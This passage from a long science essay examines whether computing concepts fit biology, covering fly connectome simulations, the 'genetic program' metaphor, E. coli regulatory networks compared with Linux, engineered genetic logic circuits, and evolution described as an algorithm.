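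The results depended on the actual wiring. With the true connection strengths, sugar-sensing cells activated the motor neuron that lifts the proboscis in every simulation. After Shiu and colleagues shuffled the strengths, they did so in 1 of 100 runs.

The model's mistakes also make sense. It wrongly predicted that activating an inhibitory neuron called Phantom would do nothing. In a living fly, Phantom may release the proboscis by silencing another inhibitory neuron, but in the model the second neuron is already silent. The model also leaves out chemical signals that spread beyond synapses.

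Researchers learned more from stimulating and silencing neurons here than from lesions on the chip. They knew which cells detect sugar and which one lifts the proboscis, and they could study one simple behaviour at a time, much as Jonas and Kording had recommended. The model explains part of the feeding circuit because it predicts what changing particular cells will do. This doesn't mean the circuit runs an algorithm, any more than the fly's compass does.

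A second model from 2024 covers the fly's visual system. Michigan Public (2024) reported that it can predict the behaviour of individual neurons in a living brain, which gives scientists a guess to test by experiment. Its builders took the connections from the wiring diagram, assumed that the circuit's function was to detect motion, and trained the unknown quantities until the model could detect motion. The predicted activity agreed with recordings from flies, but the predictions depend on the builders having assumed the right function.

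### Walking without a fly's brain

In March 2026, the company Eon Systems connected Shiu and colleagues' model to a simulated body. Andregg (2026), in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, claimed "91% behavior accuracy". That figure appears to be the share of Shiu and colleagues' predictions that proved correct, and those predictions concerned particular taste and grooming circuits, not the behaviour of a whole simulated fly. Two days later, Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) described the project as "still very much a work-in-progress".

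Within about two weeks, another team had connected the wiring diagram of a nematode worm to a model of a fly's body, as The Transmitter reported in *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*. In *The digital sphinx* (2026), Bingni Brunton, John Tuthill and two colleagues trained an artificial neural network to turn the worm's motor signals into leg movements. The simulated fly walked very realistically, although worms have no legs, and Brunton and colleagues call the result "biologically meaningless". Realistic walking is therefore poor evidence that a simulated brain works like a fly's, at least when a trained network sits between the brain and the legs.

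In September 2026 researchers published the first connectome of an adult male fly's whole central nervous system, including the nerve cord that controls the legs. Hobbyists soon made demonstrations of virtual flies playing video games. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, Mineault (2026) found that most of the demonstrations whose code he could find did not show a full loop from sensation to movement. The Beat Saber fly had learned one piece of music and made little use of what it saw.

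Mason McGill of the Janelia Research Campus presented a better-supported model in November 2026. The team reports that it linked each of the fly's 96 leg muscles to the motor neurons that contract it, and also linked thousands of bristles and other sensors to neurons. When the simulated fly turned, neurons running from the brain to the nerve cord were active in a pattern like that of living flies. Activating those neurons while the simulated fly walked forwards made it turn. These comparisons test the model's neural activity as well as its walking. Shuffling the connections, as Shiu and colleagues did, would show how much the match depends on the fly's wiring.

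### How much detail does a brain simulation need?

The Blue Brain Project, which the neuroscientist Henry Markram started in Switzerland in 2005, took almost the opposite approach to Shiu and colleagues. In 2015 its researchers published a simulation of a small piece of rat cortex with about 31,000 neurons. They modelled the cells' branching shapes and electrical properties in detail, but had to estimate most of the connections from general rules. Because they simulated only a piece of cortex, it was also harder to find a simple behaviour to check the simulation against, such as a fly lifting its proboscis.

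More detail in a model is useful only if researchers can measure it or test its effects. Kording, Arkhipov and colleagues (2026), in *Compiling molecular ultrastructure into neural dynamics*, argue that much of Blue Brain's visible output was modelling software, while shared measurements of how cells and synapses respond to disturbances remained scarce. Without such measurements, many different settings of a detailed model can fit the same recordings.

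Konrad Kording, who co-wrote the microprocessor study, and colleagues including Philip Shiu don't think wiring diagrams are enough either. Synapses that look alike can behave differently, depending on their molecules and the animal's state. The 6502's wiring was enough to simulate it perfectly because engineers already knew exactly how a transistor responds to its inputs, but nobody knows this for every neuron in a fly.

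Kording and colleagues propose imaging the molecules in pieces of tissue, measuring how the same tissue responds to disturbances, and training an algorithm to predict the responses from the images. They suggest starting with the retina, where researchers can control the light going in and record the nerve impulses coming out. They write that "the program fails" if the method can't produce working models even there.

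## Does a cell run a genetic program?

Biologists also describe single cells in computing terms. The best-known example is the genetic program, the idea that an organism's genome (all of its DNA) contains instructions that direct its development. Taken literally, this idea can be tested in the same way as the claim that the brain is a programmable computer. If it is true, new instructions alone should make the same cell do something else.

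### Two papers from 1961

Most writers trace the genetic program to two papers of 1961, one by the evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr and one by the molecular biologists François Jacob and Jacques Monod. For *The “Genetic Program”*, Peluffo (2015) searched archives to find out what Mayr and the two molecular biologists meant and whether they had influenced each other. Neither paper contains the exact phrase "genetic program".

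Mayr wanted biologists to be able to talk about purpose. A bird seems to fly south in autumn to avoid a hungry winter, but a winter that hasn't happened yet can't cause the flight. Mayr pointed out that a programmed computer also behaves as if it had a goal. If DNA is a program that natural selection has shaped, what the bird does is "no more or less purposive than the actions of a computer". Mayr also used the idea to separate two kinds of cause. The bird leaves when it does because of its physiology and surroundings, but it has a program for leaving because winter food was scarce over thousands of generations.

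Jacob and Monod had been studying how the gut bacterium *E. coli* digests lactose, the sugar in milk. It makes the necessary enzymes only when lactose is present. They concluded that one gene produces a substance, called a repressor, that blocks the use of the enzyme genes. In 1966 Walter Gilbert and Benno Müller-Hill isolated the repressor and showed that it is a protein, and later experiments showed that it attaches to the DNA beside those genes. When lactose enters the cell, a substance made from it binds to the repressor, which then comes off the DNA. At the end of their review, Jacob and Monod speculated that similar controls might explain how cells with the same genes come to differ. They wrote that the genome contains "blue-prints" for proteins and also "a co-ordinated program of protein synthesis". By "program" they therefore meant only the part of the genome's contents that concerns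 which proteins a cell makes and when.

Jacob and Monod may not have been thinking of computers when they wrote of a genetic program. The historian Michel Morange has suggested that they meant a schedule, like the sequence of steps for launching a rocket. Jacob later compared the DNA of an egg with a computer's magnetic tape, and his use of "program" came to resemble Mayr's. But in a 1979 television interview he said that biologists had no idea what language the program was in, and that it determined the general structure of the body but not a person's intellect.

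Peluffo found no evidence that Mayr had met Jacob or Monod before 1961, though they had many friends in common. He thinks biologists were probably already using the metaphor informally. In 1944, the physicist Erwin Schrödinger had written of a "code-script" in the chromosomes that contained the pattern of an organism's whole development.

### The genetic code

In 1961 biologists used "code" and "program" almost interchangeably. "Genetic code" now refers only to the table that matches triplets of chemical letters to amino acids, the building blocks of proteins. A cell copies a gene into RNA, a molecule similar to DNA, and a structure called a ribosome moves along the RNA three letters at a time to build the protein. With four letters there are 4³ = 64 triplets. Of these, 61 each correspond to one of 20 amino acids, and the other three mark the end of the protein. For example, the RNA sequence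 AUG GCU UGG UAA specifies methionine, alanine and tryptophan, followed by the end of the protein.

This table determines the order of amino acids in a protein, but not when a cell makes the protein, how much it makes, or what the protein will do. Liver cells and nerve cells use the same table, so it can't explain why they differ.

The ribosome seems to run an algorithm in the strict sense. It starts at a particular triplet, adds the matching amino acid, moves along three letters and repeats until it reaches a stop triplet. Danchin (2008), in *Bacteria as computers making computers*, points out that cells copy DNA, and make RNA from it, by procedures of the same form. But these procedures make long molecules, and they don't show that there is also a program for making a fly.

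### Is the program in the DNA?

The historian and philosopher of science Evelyn Fox Keller argued in 2000 that one could just as well call the cell the program and the DNA the data. The cloning of Dolly the sheep shows why it is hard to choose between these descriptions. In 1996 researchers in Scotland took the nucleus, which contains most of a cell's DNA, from an adult sheep's udder cell and put it into an egg without a nucleus. DNA that had helped maintain an udder cell now helped produce a whole lamb. If the program is whatever we change to get a different result, the egg was the program. But by the same reasoning the DNA was the program, because Dolly belonged to the breed that supplied the nucleus, not the one that supplied the egg.

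Computers don't have a sharp boundary between program and data either. The rules on a universal Turing machine's tape are a program for the machine being imitated, but they are also data for the universal machine's own fixed rules. Keller's point therefore shows that the distinction between program and data gives no special reason to put the program in the DNA, but it doesn't refute the idea of a genetic program. Nicholson (2014) reports in *The machine conception of the organism in development and evolution* that some biologists now prefer a "developmental program" that is spread throughout the fertilized egg and uses the genome as a database.

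### Forces, temperature and correction

Physical forces also shape an embryo. The gut of a chick embryo begins as a nearly straight tube attached to a thin sheet of tissue, and the tube grows faster than the sheet. In 2011 Thierry Savin, Clifford Tabin and colleagues showed that this mismatch buckles the tube into loops. When they cut the tube away from the sheet, it straightened. They got similar loops by stitching a rubber tube to a stretched rubber sheet. The length λ of each loop follows

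λ ∝ (*B*/*S*)^(1/3),

where *B* is the tube's resistance to bending and *S* is the sheet's resistance to stretching. A tube eight times harder to bend should therefore have loops twice as long. Genes affect how fast the tissues grow and how stiff they are, but no gene needs to specify the number of loops. A list of genes and their interactions, without the mechanics, would leave the loops unexplained.

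The environment can also change the outcome. In the red-eared slider, a turtle, eggs kept at 26°C hatch as males and eggs kept at 31°C hatch as females. Nicholson contrasts this sort of sensitivity with a computer program, which he says always runs the same way, but that is only true if the input is the same. A programmer could easily write "if the egg is warm, make ovaries", and Mayr's comparison was already with a computer that responds to various inputs. The turtle is therefore evidence only against the view that the genome alone fixes the result.

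Nicholson's better argument is that a program reaches its result by the same steps each time, whereas embryos reach a normal form even though the molecular events along the way vary in number, order and kind. He borrows an analogy from the philosopher John Dupré. If you ask a friend to buy a loaf of bread, you will probably get one, but any unexpected obstacle will spoil the plan if you instead give your friend step-by-step directions that begin with twelve paces north-west.

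In the 1890s the German biologist Hans Driesch separated the cells of a two-cell sea urchin embryo, and each developed into a complete but smaller larva. If each cell had been following a fixed list of instructions for its own half of the body, he would have got two half-larvae. A programmer could still imitate the embryo by giving every cell the same rules for responding to its neighbours, but then the interactions between the cells would explain the larva's shape at least as much as the rules do.

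In 1994 the biologist Lewis Wolpert asked whether the egg would one day be "computable", so that a complete description of its molecules would let us predict the embryo. Three years later, J. W. Bodnar simulated part of a fly's development by treating genes as on/off switches. Nicholson objects that real gene activity is noisy, but a simulation can imitate this noise with random numbers. More fundamentally, even a perfect simulation wouldn't show that the embryo itself runs a program.

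### Machines that make themselves

Nicholson's main objection is that people assemble, maintain and repair machines, while organisms do all of this for themselves. He thinks this makes the idea of a genetic program "logically incoherent". A computer has to exist before it can run a program, but the genetic program is supposed to build the organism that runs it.

A fertilized egg is already a working cell, with ribosomes and other machinery from its mother, so a genetic program always has something to run it. Von Neumann showed in the 1940s that a machine could in principle build a copy of itself if it contained a description of itself, a part that followed the description and a part that copied the description.

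But the inherited machinery does undermine the claim that all the instructions are in the DNA. Cells make new membrane by adding material to membrane they already have. Genes specify the membrane's proteins, but Nicholson points out that the membrane is the only template for its own three-dimensional structure. An organism therefore inherits working structures as well as DNA.

The roboticist Joshua Bongard and the biologist Michael Levin replied to arguments like Nicholson's in 2021. They think the critics are comparing organisms with twentieth-century machines, which did only what their designers had planned. Engineers now build machines that learn and whose behaviour they can't predict. Bongard and Levin had also helped to make "xenobots", and it isn't obvious whether these are machines or organisms. They are small clusters of living frog cells, built to designs that a computer found by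 trial and selection.

Their examples show that "people build machines, but organisms grow" is a poor way to distinguish the two. But if "machine" covers learning systems and clumps of frog cells, we no longer learn much about how an organism works by calling it a machine, and we don't learn whether it contains a program.

### Putting a new genome into a cell

Antoine Danchin, a geneticist at the Pasteur Institute, takes the idea of a genetic program literally. He thinks the essential feature of a Turing machine is that its tape of symbols is physically separate from the machinery that reads and changes it. If bacteria work this way, giving a cell another cell's DNA should produce a different organism.

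In 2007 Carole Lartigue and colleagues at the J. Craig Venter Institute did almost exactly this. They stripped the proteins from the DNA of one species of mycoplasma, a very small bacterium, and put the bare DNA into cells of a related species. Some of the cells produced descendants that had only the new genome and made the donor species' proteins. The experiment is better evidence than the cloning of Dolly, because the researchers transferred only DNA rather than a whole nucleus.

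This is close to the test for a program at the start of this section, since changing the DNA made the same machinery do a different job. But the two species were close relatives, and the new genome depended on ribosomes and other parts already in the cell. A mycoplasma genome would not work in *E. coli*, partly because the triplet UGA adds the amino acid tryptophan in a mycoplasma but ends the protein in *E. coli*, so many mycoplasma proteins would come out too short.

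To answer the objection that computers don't make computers, Danchin distinguishes replication from reproduction. A cell has to replicate its DNA almost exactly, letter by letter, but it only has to reproduce the rest of its machinery well enough for the daughter cells to work. The distinction is useful and fits the way bacteria divide.

He goes further and argues that because Turing machines can carry out any computation, cells can create new information and find unexpected ways to survive. The genome transplant doesn't support this, because it shows that DNA can be moved from one cell to another, not that a cell can carry out any computation. Even if someone proved that a cell could, we would learn little about what cells normally do, as the example of the card game Magic: The Gathering shows. Comparing DNA to a tape is also imperfect, because a Turing machine works on one square at a time,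 while a bacterium uses many genes at once and has thousands of ribosomes working in parallel.

### The genome as a compressed description

In *The Genomic Code* (2024), the geneticist Kevin Mitchell and the computer scientist Nick Cheney argue that neither "program" nor "blueprint" captures the indirect relationship between a genome and a body, and that both metaphors are hard to express mathematically. They propose instead that the genome is a generative model, like the AI systems that produce pictures.

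Trinity College Dublin's *Unlocking nature's code* explains an analogy between DNA and a variational autoencoder, a neural network made of an encoder and a decoder. The encoder might reduce a picture of 10,000 dots to 50 numbers, which engineers call latent variables. The decoder turns 50 such numbers back into a picture. After training on many pictures of cats, it can produce a picture of a new cat. In the analogy, evolution is the encoder, DNA holds the compressed result, and the processes of development decode it.

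This fits how most genes and traits are related. In an autoencoder, each of the 50 numbers affects many dots, and each dot depends on many of them. Similarly, a 2022 study of more than five million people found about 12,000 places in the genome where differences between people are associated with height. We would not expect this if the genome were a program in which each instruction built one part of the body.

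The analogy is weaker for evolution. An encoder computes the numbers for a particular picture, but nothing in nature computes a genome from a finished cat. Instead, genomes mutate, and the animals that carry them leave more or fewer offspring. Many computer programs also contain instructions with widespread effects. To show that the generative model is more than a better metaphor, Mitchell and Cheney would need to predict something about a particular organism that other accounts of development don't.

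### *E. coli* and Linux

Danchin also compares the genes that all cells need with an operating system, the software that manages a computer's basic resources. In *Comparing genomes to computer operating systems*, Yan and colleagues (2010) checked this comparison by measuring both *E. coli* and the kernel, or core, of Linux, whose code anyone can read.

The kernel consists of thousands of routines, each of which does a small job and can call others to do part of it. Yan's team compared the kernel's call graph, a map of which routines call which others, with a map of which genes regulate which others in *E. coli*. According to *Linux Versus E. coli* (Zimmer, 2010), the call graph had 12,391 routines, and the bacterial map drew on 1,378 known interactions. The team sorted the genes and routines into "master regulators", which control others but have nothing above them, "middle managers", which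 have something both above and below them, and "workhorses", which control nothing.

| | *E. coli* | Linux kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Master regulators and middle managers | under 5% | over 80% |
| Modules that overlap with others | 5% | about 80% |
| Parts with the most connections | regulators near the top | general-purpose routines near the bottom |
| How those parts change over time | slowly | quickly |

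The gene regulatory network of *E. coli* and the network of function calls in Linux are both hierarchies, but they have opposite shapes. In *E. coli*, a few regulators control many specialised genes, whereas in Linux many routines call a small set of general-purpose ones.

Mark Gerstein, the senior author, explained the difference in Yale University's *Scientists Explain Why Computers Crash But We Don't* (2010). Programmers save time by reusing existing routines, but they must keep adjusting them as the rest of the system changes. A bacterium has nobody to adjust its genes, and a random mutation in one that everything else needed could be fatal.

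Later data also show a pyramid in the bacterium's network. *Feedbacks from the metabolic network to the genetic network reveal regulatory modules* lists 3,277 genes and 8,740 interactions for *E. coli*, and 3,029 of those genes, or 92 per cent, regulate no others. Linux has grown much larger. The Shape of Code's *number of calls to from functions vs function length* (2026) reports 259,939 routines in the kernel in January 2026, although this count and the earlier one may not follow the same rules. Zimmer notes that human genes typically have many more switches than bacterial genes, so the human network might look more like Linux.

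Gerstein's explanation is less certain than the measurements. Villegas, Muñoz and Bonachela (2020), in *Evolution in the Debian GNU/Linux software network*, studied 14 releases of Debian, a version of Linux made up of separately installed packages. They removed one package at random, then every package that depended on it, and so on. Over the years, Debian's packages came to reuse one another more, yet a random failure disabled a smaller share of the system. Villegas and colleagues suggest this was because most of the reuse stayed within modules. So reuse doesn't have to make software more fragile. The comparison also depends on which pieces of software one counts. Debian's packages resemble gene networks fairly closely by several measures, including modularity, though gene networks have a more pronounced pyramid.

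Another problem with reading either result as evidence about genetic programs is that a map of calls between routines can look like a map of gene regulation even though their arrows mean different things. When one routine calls another, it usually waits for the other to finish and then carries on. A repressor that blocks a gene changes how often the cell copies that gene, and nothing returns to the repressor.

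### Why some parts turn up everywhere

Pang and Maslov (2013), in *Universal distribution of component frequencies in biological and technological systems*, found a much closer match when they instead compared how often components occur. They counted occurrences of each of about 44,000 gene families in 529 bacterial genomes, and of each of about 192,000 software packages on just over two million Linux computers.

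If *f* is the share of genomes or computers that have a given component, then in both cases the number of components with frequencies near *f* falls roughly as

*P*(*f*) ∝ *f*^(−1.5).

Components found in about 1 per cent of genomes or computers are about 32 times as numerous as those found in about 10 per cent, for equally narrow ranges of frequency. Both systems also have an extra group of components found in nearly every genome or computer.

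Pang and Maslov attribute this to dependencies. If a music player needs a sound package, and the sound package needs a package for opening files, anyone who installs the player gets all three, so the file package is at least as common as the player. Enzymes depend on one another in a similar way, because an enzyme that works on a certain chemical is useless unless the cell can get that chemical, often from another enzyme.

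Their model starts with a few components and adds new ones, each of which depends on an average of *D* existing components chosen at random. If *K* is the number of components that depend on a given one, directly or indirectly, then for large *K*

*P*(*K*) ∝ *K*^(−(1 + 1/*D*)),

and about *N*^((*D* − 1)/*D*) of the *N* components become nearly universal. When *D* is 2, the exponent is −1.5, and a system of 10,000 components should have about 100 that turn up almost everywhere. Pang and Maslov measured *D* as 1.7 for enzymes and 2.4 for Linux, once they had removed redundant links. These values give exponents of about −1.6 and −1.4. Enzymes usually work on two chemicals at a time, which may explain their value, but Pang and Maslov had no ready explanation for the one in Linux.

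The model predicts the overall pattern better than it predicts the popularity of any one component. The correlation between a component's frequency and the number of others that depend on it was 0.47 for packages and 0.3 for enzymes. Even so, the model shows that the shared pattern is little evidence that cells run programs. Adding new parts that depend on randomly chosen old ones is enough to produce the pattern, without instructions or anything to carry them out.

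### Writing logic into bacteria

Engineers have also tried to make the comparison true by putting logic circuits into cells. *Genetic circuit design automation* (Nielsen et al., 2016) describes Cello, software that turns a description of a circuit into a DNA sequence for *E. coli*. The user describes the circuit in Verilog, a language for designing electronic chips. Verilog is the sort of formal language Lazebnik wanted biologists to have.

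The circuits use repressors like the one Jacob and Monod studied. If a signal makes the cell produce a repressor, and the repressor blocks an output gene, then the output is on only when the signal is off. This is a NOT gate. If either of two signals can produce the repressor, the output is on only when both are off, which engineers call a NOR gate. Gates of these two kinds can be combined to produce any other logical operation. For example, three of them make an AND gate:

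| Signals A and B | Gate 1: NOT A | Gate 2: NOT B | Gate 3: on if gates 1 and 2 are both off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Cello first works out a diagram of gates that gives the right output for every combination of signals. It then assigns a repressor to each gate, simulates the circuit and writes out the DNA sequence. The assignment is harder than it would be on a chip, where wires keep signals apart. Proteins in a bacterium mix freely, so every gate in a circuit needs a different repressor.

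Each gate's switching point also has to fall between the off and on outputs of the gate that feeds it. Suppose the first gate's output is 0.1 units when off and 2 units when on. A second gate that switches at 0.5 units will respond differently to the two outputs, but one that switches at 0.05 will respond to both as if the first gate were on.

A gene can also behave differently when the DNA around it changes, so Nielsen and colleagues insulated their gates from it. EpiGenie's *Cello an automated composer for gene circuits* describes some of their methods. They added pieces of RNA that cut themselves, to give each gate's RNA a standard beginning, and they avoided repeating DNA sequences, because cells can lose the stretch between two copies.

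Nielsen and colleagues built 60 circuits, totalling 880,000 base pairs of DNA, and tested them without further adjustment. Forty-five of them (75 per cent) gave the right output for every combination of input signals, and 92 per cent of the outputs across all the circuits were right. A circuit with three input signals has eight combinations, so if the errors had been scattered at random, only about half of such circuits would have got all eight right (0.92⁸ ≈ 0.51). The higher share among all 60 circuits suggests that the errors were concentrated in a few of them.

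A genetic circuit whose logic is correct on paper can still fail in a cell. In 2017 Thomas Gorochowski, Christopher Voigt and colleagues measured the RNA in a three-signal circuit with 46 parts. They found that the copying of DNA into RNA sometimes began at unintended places and ran backwards along the DNA, and that some sequences meant to stop the copying failed. One sensor also malfunctioned because the liquid the bacteria grew in changed the activity of the cell's own genes. The circuit diagram showed none of these interactions. The researchers fixed the backward copying by adding sequences that stop copying in both directions.

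Cello's circuits are good evidence that a cell can compute a logical function, because the engineers can state the function in advance and test every input. They are weaker evidence that natural genomes are programs. The engineers needed special insulation to make genes behave like gates, and most natural genes don't have it. Also, a Verilog description of this kind specifies a circuit's connections, not a series of steps to carry out. EpiGenie notes that the original version of Cello could handle only inputs and outputs that stay constant, so it could not design a circuit that counts or keeps time.

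Researchers have since extended the method to yeast, whose cells are organised more like ours, with circuits of up to 11 regulatory proteins. A simple dynamical model predicted how these circuits would respond over several days. In *Automated design of robust genetic circuits*, Schladt and colleagues (2021) looked for different arrangements of gates that compute the same function, for 33 of the logical functions from the *E. coli* work. For 32 of the 33, they found an arrangement with better predicted performance, by a factor of up to 7.9. They also scored designs on how well they would tolerate differences between individual cells. Circuits that compute the same function can differ in this tolerance.

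## Is evolution an algorithm?

Engineers designed the DNA of Cello's circuits, but natural selection shaped nearly all other DNA. Some writers describe selection itself in computing terms, and they make different claims that need different kinds of evidence. Some mean that selection follows an abstract procedure that would work in any material. Others mean that the mathematics of learning and search applies to it. The boldest say that evolution programs organisms.

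### Dennett's mindless procedure

The American philosopher Daniel Dennett argued in *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995) that natural selection is an algorithm. *The Algorithm of Evolution*, a thesis on the subject, lists three features that Dennett thought were important in algorithms:

- they work in any material;
- each step is simple enough to need no thought;
- they always produce their result if every step goes as it should.

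Long division has all three features, and natural selection seems to have them too. If organisms vary, their offspring inherit the differences, and some variants leave more offspring than others, those variants will become more common. It doesn't matter whether DNA or something else carries the inheritance, and no step requires intelligence. Dennett cared most about the lack of intelligence, because he wanted to explain how apparent design could arise without a mind.

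Dennett used a coin-tossing tournament to show that a procedure can guarantee a result and still depend on luck. If 1,024 people toss coins in pairs and the losers of each round drop out, one person is certain to win ten times in a row, but nobody can say beforehand who it will be.

Luck matters a great deal in evolution. A new mutation that gives its carriers 1 per cent more offspring has only about a 2 per cent chance of spreading through a large population, because its first few carriers may happen to leave no young. Biologists call such chance changes genetic drift. Dennett's account can allow for drift, but the algorithm is then guaranteed only to replace some variants with others, which won't always be fitter.

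Which traits make an organism fitter also changes, partly because of the organisms themselves. In 1996 Barry Sinervo and Curtis Lively described three kinds of male side-blotched lizard in California. Aggressive males take territory from males that guard their mates, guards keep out males that sneak in, and sneaks get past the aggressive males. Each kind does well when the kind it beats is common, so the three keep replacing one another as the most common.

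Dennett argued that evolution can be an algorithm even if it has no goal, because an algorithm doesn't have to be *for* anything. He held that evolution could have produced people by an algorithm without being an algorithm for producing people. The fixed procedure is harder to identify, because inheritance, variation and unequal reproduction are conditions that a population meets rather than ordered steps. In an annual plant, a generation might count as a step, because the plants all sprout, compete and set seed at about the same time. Human births and deaths overlap, so separate human generations exist only in a biologist's model, much like the time steps in a simulation of a nerve cell.

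In *Is Evolution Algorithmic?*, Miłkowski (2009) objects that Dennett trivializes the claim that evolution is an algorithm by assuming that all natural processes are algorithmic. Miłkowski wants a claim that could be false. Simulating a process doesn't show that the process computes, so Miłkowski counts a process as algorithmic only if it has the causal structure of a computing system. Dennett's argument doesn't meet this standard. It explains how adaptation can arise without a mind, but Darwin had already explained that without describing evolution as an algorithm.

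### Selection and football betting

The mathematical comparison is more precise. Genes come in different versions, called alleles. Let *x* be an allele's share of a population, *w* its fitness (the average number of offspring its carriers leave) and *w̄* the average fitness of the whole population. In a very large population that reproduces without sex, in separate generations, the allele's share in the next generation is

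*x*′ = *x* × *w* / *w̄*.

Suppose 10 per cent of the population has an allele with a fitness of 1.1, and everyone else has a fitness of 1. The average fitness is 0.1 × 1.1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.01, so the allele's share in the next generation is 0.11/1.01, or about 10.9 per cent. Each generation multiplies the ratio of carriers to non-carriers by 1.1. At that rate the allele reaches half the population after about 23 generations and 90 per cent after about 46.

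Computer scientists, statisticians and economists have repeatedly discovered the same rule, which they call the multiplicative weights update algorithm. IST Austria's *Life as a kind of algorithm* (2014) explains it with football betting. You consult a panel of experts and give each one a weight. After every match, you increase the relative weights of the experts who predicted well. In the long run you do almost as well as the best expert, without having known at the start who that would be. In a population, the alleles correspond to the experts, their frequencies to the weights, and their fitness to the quality of the predictions.

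A common form of the algorithm is

*x*′ = *x*(1 + η*g*) / (1 + η*ḡ*),

where *g* is an expert's score, *ḡ* is the weighted average score, and η determines how strongly the weights respond. As η grows, the 1s matter less and less, and in the limit the formula becomes *x*′ = *xg*/*ḡ*. *Making the most of potential* points out that this is exactly the equation for selection.

The match doesn't show that selection is a betting algorithm. In a commentary summarised in the IST Austria article, the population geneticist Nick Barton and two colleagues noted that selection has several mathematically equivalent descriptions. Biologists can treat it as a diffusion of allele frequencies or work with the family trees of a population's members. Physicists can similarly choose between Newton's laws and the principle of least action. As with Turing-equivalent machines, we can't tell from the equivalence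 alone which description explains the most.

### Genes as players in a game

Sex complicates the formula because it breaks up combinations of genes that work well together. Chastain, Livnat and colleagues (*Algorithms, games, and evolution*, 2014) derived a version for sexual populations under weak selection, where every combination of genes has nearly the same fitness. They treated each gene as a player in a repeated game and its alleles as the moves. All the players receive the same payoff, the fitness of the combination they produce.

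*On Sex, Evolution, and the Multiplicative Weights Update Algorithm* (Meir and Parkes, 2015) gives an example that shows how the rule works, though its fitness values are too far apart to count as weak selection. Gene A has three alleles and gene B has two. At the start, 40 per cent of the carriers of each gene A allele have b₁ and 60 per cent have b₂.

| Allele of gene A | Fitness with b₁ | Fitness with b₂ | Average fitness | Share before | Share after |
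|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.70 | 25% | 17.4% |
| a₂ | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.32 | 25% | 32.8% |
| a₃ | 1.3 | 0.8 | 1.00 | 50% | 49.8% |

The average fitness of the population is 1.005, and each allele's share is multiplied by its own average fitness divided by 1.005. An allele therefore spreads if its average fitness across the alleles it is combined with is above 1.005. *Multiplicative Updates in Coordination Games and the Theory of Evolution* (Chastain, Livnat and colleagues, 2012), an earlier version of the work, calls this average "mixability" and lists its simplifications, which include an infinite population, random mating, separate generations and no mutation.

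Christos Papadimitriou, one of the team, joked in *When genes play games* (2014) that the role of sex might be "to enable this algorithm". According to Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of Life* (2014), he did believe this was part of its role but had not proved it.

Reshef Meir and David Parkes found two problems. The first is the assumption that the alleles of different genes stay statistically independent, so that knowing an organism's allele of gene A doesn't help predict its allele of gene B. Selection disturbs this independence. In the example, the combination a₁b₁ would make up 8.8 per cent of the next generation if the genes were still independent, but it makes up 9.4 per cent with the usual amount of mixing between unlinked genes. Such differences can build up over generations, even under weak selection, if genes mix rarely enough.

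Meir and Parkes repaired the theorem by averaging each allele's fitness over the partners it actually has. The rule then holds for any fitness values and any starting population, as long as selection comes before mixing. But it gives only the share of each allele, not of each combination. Running the algorithm separately for each gene, ignoring the combinations, could produce a very different population from the real one.

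The other problem is about what evolution maximises. Chastain and colleagues had shown that each gene ends up with little "regret", meaning that no single allele, used throughout, would have done much better on average. Low regret does not guarantee high fitness. Suppose a₁b₁ has a fitness of 1.01, a₂b₂ has 1.03, and the two mixed combinations have 1.00. If everyone is a₁b₁, changing either gene alone lowers fitness, so neither gene has any regret, even though a₂b₂ is fitter. In simulations with random fitness values, Meir and Parkes found that most populations did not settle on the best combination.

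New mutations can release a population from such a trap. *Game changing mutation* (Edhan and Hellman, 2025) treats a new allele as a new move that changes the game. If an allele a₃ appears with a fitness of 1.02 when paired with b₁, the population will leave a₁b₁. In the paper's model, which assumes that genes mix fully, average fitness rises until the population reaches a combination that no single change can improve. The population stays there until another suitable mutation occurs.

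This work adds fairly little for biologists. Population geneticists already had the equations, and some had proposed, based on simulations, mixability as an explanation for sex. The game gives them another way to derive results and a link to a large body of mathematics about algorithms. Nobody in this exchange used it to predict anything about a real species that the older equations had missed.

### What can evolve?

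In his 2009 paper *Evolvability*, the computer scientist Leslie Valiant asked which kinds of behaviour natural selection could produce in a reasonable time. In his model, an organism responds to its conditions, for instance by making a protein when certain chemicals are present. An ideal function specifies the best response to each set of conditions, and an organism's performance is how well its responses match the ideal on average. Random mutations produce variants, and selection favours those that perform better in a limited number of trials. A class of functions is evolvable if this process gets close to any ideal in the class within a number of generations that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

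Suppose an organism does best to make a protein only when chemicals A and B are both present, and each is present half the time, independently of the other. An organism that always makes the protein is right in 25 per cent of cases. A mutation that makes it respond only when A is present raises this to 75 per cent, and a second mutation that makes it require B as well raises it to 100 per cent. Each mutation improves the response, so selection can favour each one.

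Now suppose there are 20 chemicals, and the best response is to make the protein when an odd number of a particular ten are present. An organism that counts only nine of the ten, or all ten and an eleventh, is right half the time, which is no better than guessing. There are 2²⁰, or about a million, possible sets of chemicals to count, and an organism's performance doesn't improve until it counts exactly the right set.

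According to *Simulating Evolvability as a Learning Algorithm* (2025), Valiant proved that functions like the first example are evolvable when all combinations of inputs are equally likely, but odd-or-even functions are not. Vitaly Feldman then proved, as *Statistical Queries and Statistical Algorithms* (2020) explains, that evolvability in this model is equivalent to a restricted kind of machine learning, in which the learner finds out only how well each guess correlates with the right answers. In the model, selection therefore can't efficiently produce anything that such a learner can't efficiently learn.

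The model's ideal function summarises which responses happen to leave more offspring, and is not a goal. Valiant and others later allowed the ideal to drift over time, and Varun Kanade added sexual reproduction. These extensions answer part of the objection about changing environments. Connecting the model with organisms is harder. Kaznatcheev (2013), in *Complexity of evolutionary equilibria in static fitness landscapes*, noted that only computer scientists were working with it, and *Simulating Evolvability as a Learning Algorithm* still found few tests of its results even in simulations. The model gives a clear theory of what selection could achieve, but biologists would need to know which functions real organisms compute before they could learn much from it.

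### Mountains that turn into mazes

Artem Kaznatcheev chose a model that biologists already used, the fitness landscape. In 1932 the geneticist Sewall Wright pictured evolution as movement over such a landscape, where each point is a possible combination of genes, neighbouring points differ by one mutation, and height represents fitness. A local peak is a combination that no single mutation can improve. Wright recognised that a population might get stuck on a low peak, but he thought selection would "easily carry the species to the nearest peak". Many biologists have since assumed that species are usually at a local peak.

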